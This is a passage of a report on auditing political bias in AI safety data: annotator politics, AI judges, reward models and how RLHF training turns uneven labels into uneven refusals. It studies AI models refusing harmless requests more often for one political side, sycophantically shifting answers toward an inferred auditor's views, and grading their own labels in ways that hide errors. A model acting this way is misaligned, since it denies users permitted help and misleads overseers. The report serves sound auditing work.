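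The effect of politics on ratings of anti-Black posts also disappeared in the larger set of posts. The five original posts may have been unusual, or 173 annotators may have been too few to detect the effect. The first result is reliable for those five posts because it comes from 641 annotators, but five posts can't represent everything that counts as racist under a harm rule.

Some attitudes predicted the ratings better than politics did. Among the 641 annotators, scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated at −0.57 with ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, and a weaker effect remained in the larger set. But the scale includes items such as whether minorities are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights", and its scores correlated at 0.70 with conservatism. Some people who agree with that statement would call it a political opinion. An auditor should therefore be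 cautious about using the scale to separate prejudice from politics.

The anti-Black posts raise a similar problem because they range from open prejudice to contested opinion. In one, the writer says they dislike Black doctors, which almost any rule against racism would cover. In another, the writer asks why there is no white history month. Many people would find that racist too, but others would call it a right-coded complaint about unequal treatment. The correlations average over all five posts, so they don't show how much of the disagreement concerned each kind.

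The study also has no left-coded posts to compare with the right-coded ones. African American English is a dialect, not a political viewpoint, and a profane post about mosquito bites isn't political either. The results therefore show that annotators' politics can affect labels, but they do not measure viewpoint asymmetry. Sap and colleagues also asked annotators for their personal opinions without defining toxicity, and they acknowledge that detailed definitions could reduce the variation.

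### Harm ratings of requests to an AI assistant

A newer study is closer to chatbot safety data. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, which gave 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0 (illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children).

A language model wrote the requests by turning each of 5,692 existing prompts into 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then chose 150 requests that covered many kinds of harm but were mostly borderline. One request that divided the annotators was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

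Liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings than conservatives, men gave lower ratings than women, and more educated people gave lower ratings than less educated people. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings.

All of these effects were small. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance across all 15,000 ratings. Adding combinations of traits, such as politics together with experience of online abuse, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Requests involving crime, self-harm or harm to children received the highest ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones.

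Li and colleagues also tested interactions between annotators' traits and features of the requests. In the largest one involving politics, harm to children raised liberals' ratings more than conservatives', but the effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations. They did not code requests as left-coded or right-coded, so they could not test the interaction that matters most to a political audit, between an annotator's politics and a request's political slant. Even a large interaction of this kind could have gone unnoticed if only a few of the 150 requests were political. Because every annotator rated every request, an auditor could code the political requests and run that test on the published ratings.

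Annotators differ more than the 2.3% figure might suggest. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. People evidently have fairly stable standards of their own, which their politics, age and education mostly don't explain. Balancing an annotator pool by politics will therefore leave a lot of disagreement.

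### Why the two studies differ

Liberals were stricter than conservatives about anti-Black posts in one study and more lenient about requests to an AI assistant in the other, most likely because the content differed. American liberals and conservatives often disagree about what counts as harm when the subject is racism, and Sap and colleagues chose posts to bring out that disagreement. Li and colleagues spread their requests across crime, privacy, fraud, self-harm and many other topics, and the parties don't obviously disagree about most of these. Neither side was stricter about everything even within the earlier study, where conservatives were stricter than liberals about swearing.

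The questions also differed. A person can find a post deeply offensive without thinking it dangerous, and may not be offended by a request for information that they consider dangerous.

Averaging probably also explains part, but not all, of why the effect of politics looks larger in the earlier study. The correlation of −0.37 means that politics accounted for about 14% of the variance in annotators' five-post averages, which is not the same as the variance in single ratings. Averaging removes much of the noise and all of the variation between posts. Suppose 30% of the variance in single ratings comes from the items, 20% from stable differences between annotators and 50% from everything else. A trait that explains 2% of the variance in single ratings will then explain 0.02 / (0.20 + 0.50/5), or about 7%, of the variance in five-item averages.

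A 2% figure for a whole data set does not rule out a serious problem on immigration or gender. Similarly, a large effect on five posts about race is weak evidence about requests concerning malware.

### Guessing what the other side finds offensive

Some developers ask annotators to judge what other people would find harmful, rather than give their own opinion. People are not very good at making this judgment about their political opponents.

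In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) studied 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 Americans rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. The raters said whether the comment offended them and whether it would offend members of the other two groups, which the researchers call "vicarious offense".

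Cohen's kappa measures how much the groups' majority verdicts agree, with 0 meaning chance agreement. On general political comments, Democrats and Republicans agreed only moderately about what offended them, with a kappa of 0.34. Neither group guessed the other's answers well, with a kappa of 0.38 for Republicans' guesses about Democrats and 0.37 for Democrats' guesses about Republicans.

The most useful finding for an audit is that people can agree with each other and still be wrong. Democrats and Independents agreed at 0.49 about what would offend Republicans, the highest figure for any pair of groups on the general comments, but their guesses matched Republicans' own answers at only 0.37 and 0.35. On comments about abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but neither group's guesses matched Democrats' answers better than chance. If nobody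 from one side is in the annotator pool, high agreement may only mean that the annotators share a mistaken picture of that side, though developers often treat it as a sign of good labels.

Agreement between the parties about what offended them personally fell to almost zero on the divisive topics, with a kappa of 0.05 on abortion and −0.01 on guns. Part of the drop probably reflects real disagreement, but kappa also falls when nearly all items receive the same label. An auditor should therefore report both kappa and the share of items each group marked as offensive.

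The wording of the question can change the labels even without a political divide. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images and consistently saw more harm to others than to themselves. An auditor should therefore copy the developer's question exactly. If that question is about harm to others, the auditor can add one about the annotator's own view and see whether the political gap changes.

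### Safety ratings without political data

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), the best-known data on how different people judge chatbot safety, can't show whether politics affects those judgments, because it didn't record the annotators' politics. The researchers collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 annotators lived in the United States and rated every conversation. The researchers recruited them to balance race and age, and also recorded their gender.

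Balancing annotators by race and gender does not necessarily balance them by politics. Among Sap and colleagues' 641 annotators, politics had no significant correlation with either. Omitting annotators' politics is unfortunate because about 14% of the conversations were on political topics, and one of the safety questions asked whether the chatbot had taken a position on a controversial subject. A "yes" to that question was enough to make the conversation count as unsafe.

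The data are still useful for judging how much a label depends on who gives it. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of all cases the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. Random error would have produced a more even split, so the experts were applying a stricter standard. A developer who replaced experts with a crowd, or a crowd with experts, would change the labels considerably even if both groups were politically balanced.

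Having many ratings per item also helps an auditor trace disagreements to particular groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed these chatbot conversations along with social media comments that had only five or six ratings each. For some of the comments, no way of dividing the annotators into groups could fully account for the disagreement. The chatbot conversations did not have this problem, though they were also less divisive. The researchers conclude that about 20 annotators per item are usually enough, far more than the three to five in most data sets. They also found that pooling items can hide group differences that run in opposite directions, as in the Reddit example, but coding each item's viewpoint first keeps those differences separate.

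Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, including some who had given every conversation the same label. This is normal practice, but someone who marks everything as safe may sincerely believe that offensive words do no harm. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere beliefs from errors. In a political audit, a filter like this could remove more people from one side, so the auditor should report how many were removed from each side and repeat the analysis with those people included.

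### How the pool and the voting rule combine

Case 2 can show how the make-up of an annotator pool slants the final labels. Liberals mark 50% of right-coded items and 20% of left-coded ones as harmful, and conservatives do the reverse. In a pool that is 80% liberal, a randomly chosen annotator marks 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% of right-coded items and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26% of left-coded ones.

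Now suppose three randomly drawn annotators vote on each item and the majority decides. If each has a probability p of marking the item, the chance that at least two do so is 3p² − 2p³. The results for three pools are:

| Pool | One annotator: right-coded | One annotator: left-coded | Majority of three: right-coded | Majority of three: left-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% liberal | 44% | 26% | 41% | 17% |
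| 50% liberal | 35% | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| 20% liberal | 26% | 44% | 17% | 41% |

In the mostly liberal pool, majority voting widens the gap from 18 points to 24. Both rates fall, but the lower one falls further because two votes for harm are harder to get when few annotators see harm. A balanced pool gives equal rates with or without voting. With these numbers, the gap after voting reaches the five-point threshold once one side makes up about 56% of the pool, which is a modest imbalance. When Weerasooriya and colleagues first recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, 66% were Democrats and 23% were Republicans.

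The calculation assumes that the three votes on an item are independent, meaning that one vote doesn't help predict the others. This is rarely true, because some items are obviously worse than others. Suppose everyone marks the worst fifth of items on each side. Liberals mark 37.5% of the remaining right-coded items and conservatives mark none, and the rates are reversed for the remaining left-coded items. Each group's overall rates are still 50% and 20%, but the mostly liberal pool's majority now marks 37% of right-coded items and 21% of left-coded ones. That gap of 16 points is slightly narrower than it would be with single votes. If the developer kept the individual votes, the auditor should redraw panels of three from them and count the results instead of using the formula.

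A balanced pool can produce equal rates and still label individual items inconsistently. Under the original assumptions, a right-coded item has a 50% chance of a harm label if three liberals judge it and a 10% chance if three conservatives do. These differences average out over thousands of items, but any particular label may still depend on which annotators were assigned to the item.

Political differences between annotators can also carry over into models trained on their labels. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate models on labels that Democrats, Republicans and Independents had given to comments on LGBTQ+ news. The models' labels differed less than the annotators' had, but still showed traces of each group's politics.

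### Politics, privacy and who is right

An auditor usually has to rely on annotators to report their own politics, and some have a reason to misreport them. Sap and colleagues paid people two or three cents for a short survey about their race and politics, and its title encouraged conservatives to take part. Those who qualified could then take a survey that paid $4.33. The researchers needed to recruit this way to find enough conservatives, but it may have tempted some liberals to claim to be conservative, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. An auditor could catch some of these people by not revealing which answers qualify and by asking about politics again at the end in different words.

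Broad political labels also hide differences in people's views on particular issues. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that someone can be conservative about public spending and liberal on social issues. For an audit of labels on content about immigration, annotators' views on immigration are probably more informative than their party. Asking about specific issues matters even more outside the United States. An auditor could have asked the Peking University annotators how free they thought people should be to criticise a government, whereas asking whether they were Democrats or Republicans would have been pointless.

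Conservatives are scarce among American crowdworkers, and the few who sign up may be younger or spend more time online than conservatives in general. Giving their answers more weight corrects for their small share of the sample, but it can't supply the views of people who never took part. If an audit has only 15 conservatives, two or three unusual ones can also change the result.

Political opinions are sensitive information, and European Union law gives them special protection. Annotators may reasonably fear that their employer will treat them worse if it knows their politics. In a team as small as the Peking University project's 28 annotators, age, sex and politics together could identify a person without a name. An outside organisation can collect the answers, store them separately from names, and give the developer results only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people. Answering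 should be voluntary, although the people who decline may differ politically from those who agree.

Finally, disagreement between groups doesn't show which group is right. If liberals mark half of the right-coded items as harmful and conservatives mark a fifth, liberals may be too harsh, conservatives may be too lenient, or the harm rule may be too vague to give an answer. To find out, reviewers with opposing politics have to compare the disputed items with the rule. Under a rule against racial insults, they would probably agree that annotators who passed the post about Black doctors missed a violation, and that those who marked a harmless post in African American English were wrong to do so. They might never agree about white history month. In that case the rule needs to be clearer, because a balanced panel or jury would only choose between readings of it.

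## Checking the models that do the labelling

In a pool of human annotators, individual political slants may partly cancel out. A model that labels a whole data set is more like one annotator judging every item, so its slant can affect all the labels. But a model is easier to test than a person. It can label thousands of matched pairs in a few hours, and if the auditor submits each item separately, one version of a pair can't influence the label the model gives the other.

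### How models produce labels and scores

A safety classifier returns a score, usually from 0 to 1, and marks an item as harmful if the score passes a threshold. Developers often don't document the threshold. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven moderation systems and inferred thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI's filter and 0.63 for Mistral's.

The threshold determines which score differences change a label. Suppose the left-coded version of a pair scores 0.35 and the right-coded version scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.40 marks only the second, while a threshold of 0.63 marks neither. A pair scoring 0.70 and 0.95 has a wider gap, but either threshold marks both versions. The auditor should report score gaps as well as mismatched labels, because the developer may later move the threshold.

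An AI judge reads the item, usually with a written rule, and gives a verdict. It can also give a score, but the same score can come with different verdicts for different groups. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large's verdict switched to "hateful" at a score of around 0.4 for sentences about "Christians" and "woke people" but around 0.5 for "Asians". The model also often refused to score sentences containing slurs. An auditor should count such refusals for each side, because dropping them could hide a gap. A judge's stated certainty can't replace these checks, because *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that models labelling hate speech were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

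A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number with no fixed scale. Its training compares only responses to the same prompt, so an auditor can't directly compare the scores of answers to two different requests. The auditor can instead measure how strongly the model favours refusal for each version of a request and take the difference:

D = [R(refusal) − R(answer)] for the right-coded request − [R(refusal) − R(answer)] for the left-coded request

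In the earlier example about border control, the first part is 1.39 and the second is 0, so D is 1.39. An even-handed model would give a D close to zero. To compare reward models that use different scales, the auditor can count how often each one prefers the refusal for only one version of a pair.

### Changing the wording and the judge

The auditor should run the same pairs under several wordings of the rule. If a judge marks right-coded versions 2 or 3 percentage points more often under three wordings and 11 points more often under a fourth, the fourth wording is probably causing the larger gap. A gap of about 10 points under all four suggests a problem with the model or with something the wordings share.

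Breaking the labelling rule into smaller questions can help locate the source of a political asymmetry. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist method for detecting hate speech. An auditor might ask separately whether a post insults a group, whether the rule protects that group and whether the writer is quoting someone else. If only the answers about quotation differ between the two political sides, the auditor knows which instruction to revise.

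The labelling model's instructions shouldn't hint at the auditor's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave left-leaning answers by default but moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. They moved eight times as far in this direction as in the other. Models that started further left had less room to move left, which may explain part of the difference. The study measured opinions rather than harm labels, but leaving out such hints has no downside.

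Information about who wrote an item can also affect its label. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added markers of the speaker's identity to text and found that some hate-speech labels changed, at rates that varied by ethnicity. Larger models were more stable. If the original labeller could see usernames or profiles, the auditor should also test whether changing them changes the label.

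Comparing judges from different developers shows whether a gap is specific to one model, but a gap is hard to detect when a judge scores almost every sentence high. On hostile sentences, Mistral's filter gave an average score of 0.943, and the middle half of its scores spanned only 0.014. Its gap of 0.03 between "Christians" and "woke people" may therefore be small because the scores had little room to differ, so milder sentences would be a better test.

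Models that agree about hostile sentences may still disagree about positive ones. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's filter gave positive sentences about white nationalists hate speech scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's filter scored them at 0.02. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's filter gave 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. A rule against praising hateful movements might justify a high score, but the researchers deliberately gave the prompted models no definition of hate speech. An auditor should supply the developer's rule wherever the system accepts one.

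### Comparing a model with a balanced panel

Models can agree on labels that are unfair, so the auditor also needs a politically balanced panel. Items on which the two halves of the panel disagree are the most informative.

Suppose the left half marks 60 right-coded items as harmful that the right half does not, and the right half marks 60 left-coded items as harmful that the left half does not. A model marks 48 of the first group (80%) and 30 of the second (50%), a gap of 30 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16. A model that was merely strict would mark a high share of both groups. If the auditor had counted how often the model agreed with each half, without separating left-coded from right-coded items, a strict model could have looked politically biased whenever one half marked more items than the other.

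Fasching and Lelkes's published results do not include a human panel, but the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication reports that the two researchers are comparing the systems with human perceptions of hate speech.

### Judges with partisan personas

The persona experiment in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* also shows how large the tilt can be. The researchers started with 200,000 descriptions of invented people. Each model answered a political questionnaire in character, and the researchers then selected 400 politically extreme personas per model. The models then labelled 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the original data set classed as hateful. The table shows the share of posts that each model marked as hateful:

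| Model | Persona | Posts attacking Democrats | Posts attacking Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Left | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Right | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The two larger models' personas protected their own side, but the smallest model's left-wing personas marked more posts than its right-wing ones, whichever party the posts attacked. The interaction between persona and target, calculated as for human annotators, is 2.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.7 for Qwen2.5-32B and 28.4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

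An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this. On 10,000 more general posts, Llama-3.1-70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% on average with one.

Personas with no stated politics can also change labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four models personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and the models' hate-speech labels varied noticeably. Some of the label changes under partisan personas may therefore be general instability. But instability alone wouldn't make left-wing and right-wing personas protect opposite parties.

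Safety training may make models harder to bias. Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones and found that the safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%) and less affected by political personas. They caution that the models may have differed in other ways. A model that ignores its persona can still have a default slant, so an auditor should also run the judge without a persona and check whether its labels are closer to those of the left-wing or right-wing personas.

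### Guardrails and neutral labels

Safety training might also make a model reluctant to say that a text takes sides. Rogers and Zhang (2025) studied this in *A bias towards neutrality?*, using posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral, but experts who reviewed its labels changed many from neutral to pro-Russian.

Rogers and Zhang gave the same task to four open models. They had already compared the models' guardrails using prompts designed to draw out stereotypes about more than 170 social groups, and found that Llama-2 had the strictest, followed by Mistral, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon. All four models labelled most posts neutral, and those with stricter guardrails did so more often.

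This is weak evidence that guardrails caused the neutral labels. Four models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24, and the differences between them were small. Falcon often completed offensive stereotypes, yet it labelled posts neutral almost as often as Llama-2 did.

The instructions may have contributed, because they defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. The experts changed one label to pro-Russian for a post about Hungary's refusal to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The post arguably fits the definition of neutral, even if the person who posted it wanted to help Russia. The experts could also see GPT-3.5's labels as they corrected them, so their judgements weren't fully independent of the model's.

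The study measured political stance rather than harm, but the same error could affect harm labels. If a rule covers propaganda and the judge labels subtle propaganda as neutral, it will miss more propaganda from whichever side writes more subtly.

### Reward models trained on facts

Reward models can lean left even when their training data contain almost no political content. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models, trained on human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

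The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four data sets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of the language model Pythia. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further. The lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions. On taxation, the reward models preferred right-leaning statements.

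Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data. It made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of each of the others, and they removed what they found before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as using "not" more often. A simple model that learned only from short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one data set but not on the other three, so style probably explains little of it.

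Another explanation comes from Hagendorff's argument about honesty, that a model trained to prefer the truth will prefer the side that is more often right. This could explain the lean on climate change. It is less convincing for taxation, where the lean reversed, or for pairs in which both statements are opinions.

The lean could also have come from Pythia itself, since the researchers built all 12 combinations on it. Evidence is mixed about the politics of models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that these models' policy recommendations leaned left, though generally less than those of finished chatbots. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research that found models were further to the right before this training than after it.

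The test statements are another possible source. If GPT-3.5 wrote better arguments for the left, a reward model might have scored them higher for their quality rather than their politics. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to match style and length and checked the results, but they acknowledge that text written by a model can carry that model's biases.

### What comes from the base model

A developer builds a reward model by further training an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

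Reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. An earlier analysis of the ten models attributed 27% of the variance in their word rankings to the base model.

The researchers found the same contrast in Llama and Gemma before any reward training. They treated the difference between two language models as a reward that would turn one into the other:

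r(x, y) = c(x) + β · ln[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities of answer y after prompt x, β sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. They then weighted the result to ignore words that neither model was likely to use. In all 21 comparisons between versions of the two models, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

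To see how much preference data could change this, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models built on Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across runs of different sizes, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

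Christian and colleagues present pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, as a source of the bias that Fulay and colleagues left unexplained. That is plausible, but Christian and colleagues measured values rather than politics. Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Conservatives emphasise authority, loyalty and sanctity, so neither pattern is clearly left-wing or right-wing. A more direct test would measure Pythia's own preferences between the political statements and then repeat the training on other base models.

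An auditor can separate the influence of the labels from that of the base model by training four small reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two versions of the labels. Suppose that with the original labels, the reward models prefer refusal more often for right-coded requests than for left-coded ones, by 12 percentage points on one base model and 8 on the other. After relabelling, the gaps are 5 and 1. The labels then account for 7 points on either base model, and the choice of base model accounts for 4 points with either version of the labels.

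### Whose opinions reward models favour

Another way to audit a reward model is to compare its scores with people's survey answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models, using 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

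Elle then scored how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, from 0 (the greatest possible distance) to 1 (a perfect match).

The overall match depended mainly on which reward model was used. In a second data set, covering people from many countries, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models' rankings of the groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 for all groups and 0.83 for political parties. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and they matched groups with more extreme political ideologies relatively poorly.

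That last result may partly reflect a lack of preference between answers rather than a preference for moderate views. If a reward model scores four answers equally, each gets 25%. A moderate group whose answers split 20–30–30–20 would have a match of about 0.97. A group at one end of the scale, splitting 70–20–5–5, would have a match of 0.65, and so would its mirror image at the other end. Both ideological groups would rank below the moderates, even though the model scored every answer the same.

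Both this study and the one by Fulay and colleagues tested the reward model UltraRM, which had the strongest left lean of the three existing models in the Fulay study. The results don't contradict each other, because one test compares paired statements and the other compares whole patterns of answers. Paired requests and responses are more relevant to an audit of harm labels.

Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a target group in the prompt, but this barely changed how well they matched that group. Rewriting the instructions may therefore affect a reward model much less than it affects an AI judge. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so an auditor should test the current model before relying on this result.

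### When the same model labels and grades

An audit can miss a model's labelling mistakes if the same model grades it. Suppose a model wrongly marks 100 of 1,000 harmless right-coded items as harmful, but only 20 of 1,000 harmless left-coded ones. The error rates are 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points. If the same model reviews those labels and repeats its original verdict 90% of the time, it will identify only 10 errors on the right and 2 on the left. The apparent gap falls to 0.8 points, below the five-point threshold.

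The same problem can arise earlier in an audit. A model that writes the test items may make one side's versions more extreme, and a model that grades severity may rate every item it is biased against as severe. Changing the prompt or hiding the earlier labels helps only a little if the model would still produce the same judgement.

Using a grader from another developer is better but not sufficient, since models can share a bias. In Rogers and Zhang's study, five models, including GPT-3.5, largely agreed with one another and disagreed with the experts. An auditor who treated agreement between models as proof would have missed the experts' objections.

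People therefore need to make some of the judgements. Besides checking the test items, the balanced panel should review a random sample from each side without seeing the models' labels. The sample should include items the labeller marked as harmless.

An AI grader can then grade the remaining items if its error rates, measured against the panel, are low and similar on both sides. If it misses 30% of the wrong labels on right-coded items but only 10% on left-coded ones, using it to grade more items will make the result look more precise without making it fairer.

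## How uneven labels become uneven refusals

Uneven labels matter to users only if they change what the finished chatbot does. Training can widen or shrink a gap in the labels, and it can produce uneven refusals even when every label is correct. An auditor therefore can't judge the effect from the labels alone.

### How training can widen a gap

Suppose annotators compare a refusal with a helpful answer for many matched requests, and they prefer the refusal 50% of the time when the request is left-coded and 70% of the time when it is right-coded. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the refusal and the answer equal scores for left-coded requests, since ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, but scores the refusal ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher for right-coded ones.

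The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty limits how far the chatbot can exploit errors in the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write out the standard goal, which is to maximise:

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

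This goal has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, define:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra turns the goal into −λ · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so the best possible trained model is π* itself. Dividing its probability of refusing by its probability of answering cancels Z(x) and leaves a simple rule:

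odds of refusal after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / λ)

Suppose the starting model refuses 10% of requests on both sides (odds of 1 to 9) and λ is 0.5. For left-coded requests, the multiplier is exp(0) = 1, so refusals stay at 10%. For right-coded requests, the multiplier is exp(0.847/0.5) ≈ 5.4, which raises the odds to about 0.6 and the refusal rate to about 38%. The refusal rates now differ by about 28 points, which is more than the 20-point gap in the labels.

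Other starting points give very different results:

| Annotators prefer refusal (left-coded, right-coded) | Refusals before training | Penalty weight | Refusals after training (left-coded, right-coded) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70% | 10% | 0.5 | 10%, 38% | 28 points |
| 50%, 70% | 10% | 0.25 | 10%, 77% | 67 points |
| 50%, 70% | 10% | 1 | 10%, 21% | 11 points |
| 50%, 70% | 1% | 0.5 | 1%, 5% | 4 points |
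| 20%, 40% | 10% | 0.5 | 1%, 5% | 4 points |

The labels differ by 20 points in every row, but the gap in refusals is small in the last two rows because the starting model almost never refuses, or because annotators usually prefer an answer to a refusal.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a response that 51% of annotators prefer. Without any penalty, the model that earns the highest average reward gives that response every time.

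Some developers have a model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.85. If every refusal scores higher than every answer, a model that refuses 10% of the time will produce at least one refusal in eight attempts about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and best-of-N will select a refusal whenever there is one.

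*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that both methods amplify any behaviour that is unusually common among a starting model's high-scoring responses. The paper mainly studies chatbots' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but the proof applies equally to refusals. In its experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

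A slant can come from a minority of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which annotators' preferences shift by 15 points in 20% of the labels. The overall preference then moves by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. In the example above, that gap would raise refusals from 10% to about 12%. Collecting more labels would not remove the shift, because a larger sample averages out random disagreement but not a consistent slant. The paper is about annotators under stress, but the same arithmetic applies to politics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

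### What the calculation assumes

The worked example assumes that the reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly for each kind of request. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all requests, so it may reduce some of the differences between kinds of request and extend others to requests that nobody labelled.

It also assumes that all refusals get one score and all answers get another. Real scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the effect. If the auditor has access to the reward model, sampling perhaps 25 responses to each request from the starting model and scoring them all is therefore safer than scoring one refusal and one answer.

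Finally, the formula describes only the end point of training. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a 70% preference for refusal would eventually raise the refusal rate from 10% to 99.8%, but a developer might stop long before that or mix in other data that reward helpful answers.

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to the annotators' choices directly. In theory it has the same optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the reward implied by a model trained this way:

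implied reward = λ · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

An auditor who has both models can calculate this for a refusal and an answer, then compare the gap between the two responses across both versions of a request. The result is unreliable for responses the starting model would almost never give, which may include refusals.

### How a phrase can become a shortcut for harm

Correct labels can also produce uneven refusals if one side's vocabulary appears mostly in harmful prompts. Training favours whatever predicts the labels, and a phrase is easier to learn than the intention behind a request. The model may therefore treat the phrase itself as a sign of harm.

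Suppose 90% of the safety prompts containing "border security" are labeled harmful, but only 10% of those containing "refugee rights" are. A user then sends a harmless request whose other words are four times as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones. If the request mentions border security, a model that treats the phrase and the other words as independent clues will put the odds of harm at 9/4, a probability of 69%. If it mentions refugee rights, the odds are 1/36, or about 3%. The model will probably refuse the first request and answer the second.

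A matched-pair test of the labels would show no asymmetry, because labellers would label both versions of a new pair the same way. The auditor would have to count how often each phrase appears with harmful and harmless labels, then test the model with requests that express the same view in different words. If the model refuses less often when a request omits the phrase, it was probably reacting to the phrase rather than the view.

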